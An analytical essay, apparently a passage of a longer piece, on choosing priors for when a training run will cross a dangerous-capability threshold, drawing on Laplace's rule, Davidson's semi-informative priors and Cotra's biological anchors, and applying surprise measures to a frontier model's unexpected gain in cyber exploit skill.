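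Anyone setting a safety limit based on log-perplexity would know much less about where to put it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set, and OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki stressed that nobody could easily have predicted those levels. He expects more such abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

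## What counts as a prior

A developer who plans a testing schedule before a training run has no results yet, so they must rely on a prior about when the model might develop a dangerous capability. This is a prior on the hazard rate if they assume the hazard is constant, or on the point at which the model crosses a threshold if they assume there is one.

To see what the priors contribute by themselves, suppose the tests in the running example return only pass or fail. After ten checkpoints, the analysts know that the model hasn't crossed the line, but they don't know that its score has climbed to 40.

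### Laplace's rule

The best-known prior on a rate comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and considered every chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. After S successes in T trials, the chance of success on the next trial is then

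(S + 1)/(T + 2).

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For a training run, each checkpoint could be a trial and a crossing could be a "success". After ten checkpoints without a crossing, the estimated probability of a crossing at the next one is 1/12, or about 8%. That estimate is at least usable, unlike the zero we get by dividing crossings by exposure.

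In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted every year since 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research, as a failed trial. The rule implies that researchers in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of success within a year and 91% within ten, which is far too optimistic for an ambitious research project.

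The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if it lasts a month.

### The length of a trial

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem using a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One seismologist counts the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of being quiet. Another counts each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They disagree because they started from different priors. Before any observations, the first would have given a quiet decade a 50% chance, and the second 9%.

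Their repair is to divide the record into more and more trials, each shorter than before. The answer then settles down. If nothing has happened in a period of length T, the chance that nothing happens in a further period of length t is

T/(T + t).

In the running example, this gives a 9% chance of a crossing before checkpoint 11 and a 50% chance in the remaining ten checkpoints. How often the developer tested no longer matters.

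The repaired rule still gives very high probabilities early in a run. After one clean checkpoint, it puts the chance of a crossing at 50% before the next checkpoint and 95% by the end of the run. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

It also leaves open which quantity to measure. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints and the developer counts from the first. By checkpoint 10, nine intervals have passed without a crossing and ten remain, so the chance of a crossing in the rest of the run is 10/19, or 53%. If the developer counts doublings of compute instead, about 3.3 have passed by checkpoint 10 and one remains, so the chance is 1/4.3, or 23%. Dividing either scale more finely won't remove the difference.

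When Davidson measures trials in compute, he prefers to use percentage increases, because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of compute AGI would require. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years as trials and 15% with compute, although part of that gap comes from the later starting date he used for compute. These estimates are now old, but they show how much the definition of a trial can matter.

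### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution is to put some background knowledge into the prior. He replaces Laplace's even spread over the possible rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve whose two parameters work like counts of imaginary crossings and imaginary clean trials. Laplace's prior is Beta(1, 1). With Beta(1, 19), the analyst starts as if they had seen one crossing in 20 trials, so the chance of a crossing on the first real trial is 1 in 20. Each clean checkpoint adds 1 to the second parameter. After ten, the distribution is Beta(1, 29) and the chance of a crossing at the next checkpoint is 1 in 30.

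More generally, the chance after n clean trials is

1/(N + n/v),

where 1/N is the chance on the first trial and v is the number of imaginary crossings, which Davidson calls virtual successes. A high v means the analyst is confident about the rate and will change their mind slowly. Starting from 1 in 20, ten clean checkpoints lower the forecast only to 1 in 21 if v is 10, but to 1 in 120 if v is 0.1. Davidson favours values between 0.5 and 1, mainly because the resulting updates seem reasonable to him.

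This also deals with the length of a trial, as long as the analyst chooses the prior to match a belief about a fixed stretch of training. Beta(1, 19) implies a 51% chance of a crossing in the 20 checkpoints. If the developer tests twice as often, Beta(1, 38) for each half-interval expresses the same belief. After ten full intervals without a crossing, both priors give a 1 in 30 chance of a crossing in the next full interval.

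The analyst must also decide when to start counting. Davidson counts failures only once they are evidence about later chances. If the model had too little training to have any chance of passing the cyber test at the first five checkpoints, those five results are not evidence. That leaves five failures to count, and the forecast is 1 in 25 instead of 1 in 30.

One weakness Davidson lists is that his method ignores evidence about how close AGI is and how fast researchers are approaching it. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) calls the method an outside view, because it relies on comparisons with other technologies, and contrasts it with an inside view based on how AI development works.

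### Biological anchors

The inside view in that comparison is a prior on a threshold. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She didn't know the answer, so she spread probability over a very wide range of amounts.

She based the range on six hypotheses, most of which compare training with a biological process. The weights below are hers, and the medians come from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

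| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback within minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
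| Long horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback over weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

The three horizon hypotheses share a calculation. Cotra assumed that the model would need about ten times as much computing per second as a human brain, and used the proportions of existing networks to estimate its number of weights. She then used a scaling law to estimate the number of training examples, and multiplied that number by the horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. This is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to manage a long project. She considered the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

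She then revised the distribution to reflect what had already happened. She reasoned that if 10²³ operations were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, since AlphaStar, a game-playing program, used about that much compute and cost only around a million dollars to train. She removed all the probability below 10²³ operations and a gradually shrinking share of the probability from there up to 10²⁷. The lifetime hypothesis lost about 30% of its probability, the short-horizon hypothesis about 10%, and the others less than 5% each.

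A developer can treat clean checkpoints in the same way. A clean test result rules out the possibility that the capability appeared earlier in training, which makes each later point more likely. If the test might have missed the capability, the developer should remove only part of the probability from the earlier points, as Cotra did between 10²³ and 10²⁷.

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft, objected to averaging hypotheses that contradict one another. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes the review, where he argued that the hypotheses all measure the same thing, so in principle their distributions should be multiplied together. Suppose one forecast puts a crossing at checkpoint 8 and another at checkpoint 18, each with a margin of 1. Averaging them gives two separate peaks, while multiplying them gives a single peak at checkpoint 13, where neither forecast expected the crossing.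 Roodman acknowledged that this is odd, and mostly wanted people to look for ways to reconcile the hypotheses.

Commenters replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses rather than repeated measurements, which seems right. If at most one of the two forecasts is correct, ten clean checkpoints should move about 98% of the weight to the later one. Multiplying the forecasts beforehand would leave the developer watching checkpoint 13 without good reason.

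Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that the central date in Cotra's report, around 2050, now looks much too late. This is mainly because she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Most of her other assumptions held up fairly well.

The same mistake is possible with a single run. A compute threshold applies only to the recipe it was estimated for. If a new recipe lets the model learn three times as much from each operation, a capability that would have appeared at checkpoint 15 under the old recipe appears at checkpoint 5.

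### Clean tests that move forecasts in opposite directions

Suppose Alice and Bob both think there is a 1 in 20 chance of a crossing before the first checkpoint. Alice thinks the hazard is constant and has a Beta(1, 19) prior on it. Bob thinks the crossing point is fixed and equally likely to be in any of the run's 20 intervals.

After ten clean checkpoints, Alice lowers her forecast for the next one from 1 in 20 to 1 in 30, because the rate is probably lower than she thought. Bob raises his from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, because the crossing wasn't in the first ten intervals and so must be in one of the other ten.

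Bob's forecast rises so fast partly because he was certain that the crossing would happen during the run. A more cautious Bob might give a 50% chance that it would happen after checkpoint 20, and spread the other 50% evenly over the 20 checkpoints. His forecast for the first checkpoint would then be 1 in 40.

| Clean checkpoints so far | Alice | Bob, certain of a crossing | Bob, 50% beyond the run |
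|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 |
| 10 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 |
| 15 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
| 19 | 1 in 39 | Certain | 1 in 21 |

After ten clean checkpoints, cautious Bob and Alice make the same forecast for the next one. But his forecast is rising while hers is falling, so they would disagree about whether to test more or less often from then on.

Cautious Bob also becomes more confident that the run will finish without a crossing. His chance of a crossing in the rest of the run falls from 50% at the start to 33% after ten clean checkpoints, while Alice's falls from 51% to 26%. Bob's risk at the next checkpoint still goes up, because the 33% is spread over only ten remaining intervals. A developer who asks whether clean tests are reassuring therefore needs to say whether the question is about the next checkpoint or the rest of the run.

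### The shape of the prior

Thresholds do not always make the forecast rise. Alice's prior on the rate implies a distribution over crossing points, in which the chance of getting through n checkpoints without a crossing is 19/(19 + n). Bob could adopt this distribution, just as he could copy her exponential one earlier. He would then give the same forecasts as Alice throughout the run, and they would disagree only about a repeat with a new seed.

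Bob's new prior puts 5% on the first interval, about 4.52% on the second, and less on each one after that. When the first checkpoint shows no dangerous capability, he removes its 5% and scales up the rest, so the second interval's share becomes 4.76%. His forecast has fallen because this is still below 5%. With an even spread, the shares didn't decline from one interval to the next, so nothing offset the scaling up.

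Sevilla and Erdil give an even clearer example when they derive their repaired version of Laplace's rule a second time, without using a rate. They imagine computer programs that print k zeros and then ones forever, and they give each program a probability proportional to 1/k². Every program has a fixed crossing point, but the observer doesn't know which program is running. After N zeros, the chance of at least N more is 50%, as in the formula T/(T + t). The probability that the next digit is a one falls as the zeros accumulate because the prior has a heavy tail, meaning it leaves a lot of probability on very distant crossing points.

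Davidson makes a similar point about his own method. He doesn't think AI research is literally a series of independent trials, and says we can treat the distribution over the total time or compute needed for AGI as the real prior. His method can't express an end-point by which AGI will probably have arrived, so it can't produce cautious or certain Bob's even spread.

Priors based on rates can also produce rising forecasts. Davidson tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, each with its own unknown chance of success. The chance of finishing on the next trial was very low at first, then rose to a peak and slowly declined. After a few decades, it was within a factor of two of the chance in his simple model.

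Whether a forecast rises can depend on the units. Suppose Bob thinks the crossing lies between checkpoints 1 and 1,000 of a hypothetical very long run, and that every doubling of compute in that range is equally likely to contain it. The probability he gives to a crossing at the next checkpoint falls from 10% at checkpoint 1 to about 2% at checkpoint 10. But the probability he gives to a crossing within the next *doubling* rises from 10% to 15% over the same period, and reaches 30% at checkpoint 100. Cotra's distribution covers many more orders of magnitude, so it would behave similarly over much of its range.

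Within a single training run, the forecasts depend on the shape of the prior, regardless of whether it began as a prior on a rate or on a threshold.

A developer who doesn't know which prior to use can give weight to several, as Davidson does, and adjust the weights by how well each predicted the results. If the developer starts with equal weights on Alice's prior and that of the Bob who is certain of a crossing, ten clean checkpoints raise Alice's weight to 57%, because she gave that result a 66% chance and Bob gave it 50%. The combined forecast for the next checkpoint is then 6.2%. After 19 clean checkpoints, Alice's weight is 91%, but the combined forecast has risen to 11%, because Bob is now certain that the crossing will come at the next checkpoint. Even a small weight on a prior with a definite end-point can therefore change the forecast greatly near that point.

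### Evidence for each prior

The natural evidence for a prior on the rate is how often the event has happened in similar cases. Davidson used four reference classes for AGI, including ambitious technologies that scientists were explicitly trying to build and well-known mathematical conjectures. The conjectures had the best data, with about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, but he considered them the least relevant. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for the chance of AGI in the first year, and described all the supporting arguments as fairly weak.

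A developer's own earlier runs should be a closer match. For the developer whose five runs produced three crossings in 60 checkpoints, counting them in full gives Beta(3, 57). This prior starts at 1 in 20, like Alice's, but falls only to 1 in 23 after ten clean checkpoints. Full weight is appropriate if the new run is essentially the same kind as the old ones. If the recipe has changed, the old runs should count for less, and Beta(1, 19) gives them a third of the weight. Davidson similarly suggests using more virtual successes when the cases in a reference class resemble each other, and fewer when several classes give different rates.

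The developer can form a prior on the crossing point by combining results from smaller models with an analysis of the task. In the earlier example of a cyberattack with 20 equally hard steps, the model reaches the line when its failure rate at each step falls to about 6%. Suppose three small models, each with twice the compute of the one before, fail at 20%, 14% and 10% of steps in tests. Each doubling cuts the failure rate by about 30%, so the crossing should come at about 2.7 times the compute of the largest of the three. If each further doubling could cut the rate by 20% to 40%, the crossing lies between about 2 and 5 times that compute.

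A range like this has an end-point, so clean tests within it should make the developer more worried about the next one. But the range is only as good as the analysis behind it, and a single unusually hard step could put the true crossing well outside it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends Cotra's method as a source of bounds, though he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of it. Her anchors concern the compute needed for a model that could transform the world economy, not for one that could help a novice make a pathogen, so developers would need separate bounds for dangerous capabilities.

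The two kinds of prior become hard to tell apart when the evidence is poor. If every small model fails completely, the developer has no trend to extend and may not know even the order of magnitude of the crossing point. A prior on the threshold that reflected this uncertainty would have a very heavy tail, and the forecast for the next checkpoint would fall with each clean test, much as Alice's does.

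## What counts as a surprise

A forecast also determines which results should surprise the person who made it. A result is surprising if that person's assumptions made it improbable. The standard measure is

surprise = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability they gave the result beforehand. The unit is the bit. A coin that lands heads is worth one bit, and ten heads in a row, with a probability of 1 in 1,024, are worth ten. Because of the logarithm, the surprises of independent events add up. A language model's loss on a fragment of text is the same quantity, except that it uses the natural logarithm.

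### An early crossing and a long silence

At the start of the running example, before any tests, one analyst assumes a 1 in 20 chance of a crossing in every interval. Another assumes that scores follow the trend, with an average gain of 4 points per checkpoint and noise of 2.

| Result | Constant rate | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing by checkpoint 10 | 40% (1.3 bits) | 0.1% (10 bits) |
| No crossing by checkpoint 20 | 36% (1.5 bits) | 1% (6.6 bits) |
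| Crossing between checkpoints 14 and 15 | 2.4% (5.4 bits) | 21% (2.3 bits) |

Under the constant rate, the early crossing has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the long silence has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Neither result gives the analyst who assumes that rate a reason to doubt it, but both are evidence against the trend. Somebody who began 99% sure of the trend and 1% sure of the constant rate should be only 19% sure of the trend after the early crossing. The long silence is weaker evidence and would instead leave them about 75% sure.

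The last row shows that a result can be improbable without being evidence of error. Under the constant rate, no single interval has more than a 5% chance of containing the crossing, so its exact position always carries at least 4.3 bits of surprise. The average is 5.7 bits if the constant rate is right, compared with about 3 bits under the trend if the trend is right. An analyst who assumes the constant rate is therefore always mildly surprised by the exact timing, but it would usually take a cluster of crossings from several seeds to shock them.

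An analyst who reads the scores can also be surprised before any crossing. For example, a gain of 10 points or more in a given interval carries 9.5 bits of surprise. But an analyst who picks out the most striking of a run's 20 intervals has to allow for the others. The chance of at least one such gain in the run is 2.7%, or about 5 bits.

### Luck, a wrong number or a wrong kind of forecast

Suppose the score reaches 60 at checkpoint 10. The trend may still be right, and this may be the one run in a thousand that reaches 60 so early. If so, the developer should not change its forecast for the next run. If the industry does a hundred such runs, there is about a 10% chance that at least one reaches 60 this early.

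The forecast may instead have the right form but one wrong number. If the true average gain is 6 points, we should expect a crossing at checkpoint 10. The developer should then re-estimate the slope and bring forward the forecasts for later runs. A developer who had allowed for uncertainty in the numbers would have been less surprised. In the earlier example, uncertainty about the average crossing point raised the overall standard deviation to 4.4 checkpoints. With that spread, a crossing by checkpoint 10 has a probability of about 13%, which is 3 bits of surprise rather than 10.

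The score may also jump suddenly, because the skill arrives all at once or because the developer changed the training partway through. Adjusting the forecast's slope won't fix this. The developer should instead test more often, even when scores are far from the danger threshold, and look for a measurement that changes earlier, such as the success rate at each step of a task.

The sizes of the individual gains help distinguish these cases. Nine gains of 4 and one of 24 would suggest a jump. Ten gains of about 6 would fit either a steeper slope or good luck, since 20 extra points of luck are far more likely to be spread over many gains than concentrated in one. Later gains would average 6 if the slope was underestimated and 4 if the run had been lucky. But if the seed fixes the slope for a whole run, only a run with a new seed can distinguish luck from a wrong estimate.

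A long period in which tests detect no dangerous capabilities has the same three possible explanations. The tests may also be failing to detect a skill the model already has, so the developer should check the tests before lowering the estimated slope.

### Claude Mythos Preview

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) pointed out that a model's overall loss can be predictable even though its specific abilities are not. The dangerous cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview seemed to illustrate this. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, largely because of those skills.

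The biggest change was in writing exploits, which are programs that use a known flaw to do something the software should prevent. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. It still did better than Opus 4.6 when researchers removed those two. Altogether it could use four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

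Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber tests into one index and compares models with the trend since early 2025. It puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same spring, about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

These figures apply to the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April. An earlier checkpoint was much weaker and close to GPT-5.5. Some people concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal because they had seen results from the earlier checkpoint, or from tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

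Before Mythos Preview appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was already tracking the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

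### How surprising it was

Epoch AI's interval shows that Mythos Preview was very likely ahead of the trend, but to calculate p, the probability of a lead at least as large as its 7 months, we also need to know how far models usually stray from the trend. If the typical deviation is 2 months, p is about 1 in 4,300, or 12 bits of surprise. If it is 4 months, p is 4%, or less than 5 bits, and the chance of at least one such lead among 20 releases is better than even.

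No one published a forecast beforehand that would give p directly. Epoch AI's index dates from June and includes tests that appeared after Mythos Preview. AISI's estimates came earlier, but AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction. It is also hard to measure how far Mythos Preview exceeded that curve, because AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the model completed all six every time.

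The evidence is even weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI counted 262% more serious vulnerabilities among 21 notable organisations in May 2026 than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

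### Four explanations

Forecasters may have underestimated the slope. After a year, a trend that doubles every 4.7 months will be more than 8 months ahead of one that doubles every 8 months, without any jump. AISI had already found signs of faster progress before Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also found signs of faster progress, in a test where models steal simulated money from flawed financial programs. The amount stolen had doubled every 1.1 months, or every 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. But the test had only 12 programs, and the 0.7-month figure partly reflects Mythos Preview itself. The true slope would also have to be steeper than AISI's revised estimate, since both new models beat that too.

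Another possibility is that Anthropic changed the training recipe in a way that outsiders couldn't see. Some commentators, who say they have no inside information, suspect that it used reinforcement learning directly on cyberattacks. The method is plausible because a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Anthropic denies this. Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI also sees cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress.

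Anthropic's denial doesn't rule out a change of recipe that wasn't aimed at cyber skills. Its index of general ability also rose more steeply with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic credits the gains it can identify to advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved but has not published the details. If Anthropic's account is right, the old trend may have been a good forecast for the old recipe, and people outside the company could not have known that the trend no longer applied.

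The ability may also have jumped. Results from ExploitBench, one of the tests that Cheng and colleagues used, look more like a model getting past one hard step than like steady progress. The test divides an exploit into 16 capabilities, so it shows where models fail. All the models could trigger the flaws, and models since Opus 4.6 made some progress beyond that. But only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a flaw can do. It gained full control in 21 of 41 cases, while no other model did so in the same setup.

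Results on a separate test, ExploitGym, are easier to reconcile with gradual improvement. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. If every task had 20 equally hard steps, as in the earlier example, a drop in the failure rate at each step from about 18% to 8% would be enough to produce this tenfold difference. The real tasks don't divide so evenly, and nobody has published the failure rates for individual steps.

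The difference between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview could reflect a jump within one training run, but here too the evidence is limited. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one later completed it in 6 of 10. If the checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would do at least that much better about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation that the earlier one had failed, which makes a real improvement more likely. But Anthropic hasn't said how much training separated the two, so we can't tell whether any improvement was sudden or fast but gradual.

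Finally, Anthropic may have been lucky with the random seed. In small models, luck matters most for skills that are barely within a model's reach, as reliable exploits were in early 2026. But GPT-5.5 also beat the trend. If luck acted separately in each company's run, two such results in the same spring would be a considerable coincidence, whereas a common cause, such as a steeper slope, would explain both. This is only moderate evidence against luck, because GPT-5.5's lead was smaller and its interval extends down to one month.

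### Why one run cannot settle it

All four explanations predict a model ahead of the trend, so we can't tell from its lead alone which is right. But they predict different results for later models and runs. If the slope has become steeper, later models will pull further ahead of the old trend. If there was a lasting change of recipe or a one-off jump, progress will continue from a higher level at roughly the old pace. If Anthropic was lucky, a new run of the same recipe should fall back towards the trend.

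In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it describes as a new model. It was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. In a test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, 16.6%, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. This fits a lasting step up in capability better than a much faster rate of improvement or a single lucky training run. But two months is a short time over which to measure a rate of improvement, and if Mythos 5 inherited any of Mythos Preview's training, the same lucky run may have helped both models.

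Each explanation also warrants a different response. If the slope was wrong, forecasters should bring forward their dates for every developer. If the recipe changed, they need a separate estimate for the new recipe and should ask how soon other companies could copy it. A jump would be a reason to distrust the safety margins that developers base on smooth trends, while luck would be a reason to leave the forecast unchanged. Restricting access to Mythos Preview made sense in every case, because the finished model had the skill regardless of how it was acquired.

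Anthropic could narrow the possibilities without training another model. If it still has the snapshots from the run, it could test them all on ExploitBench with the same prompts and budget. The results would show whether the skill improved steadily or jumped between two snapshots. Anthropic would have to repeat the run with a new seed to find out whether the timing was due to chance.
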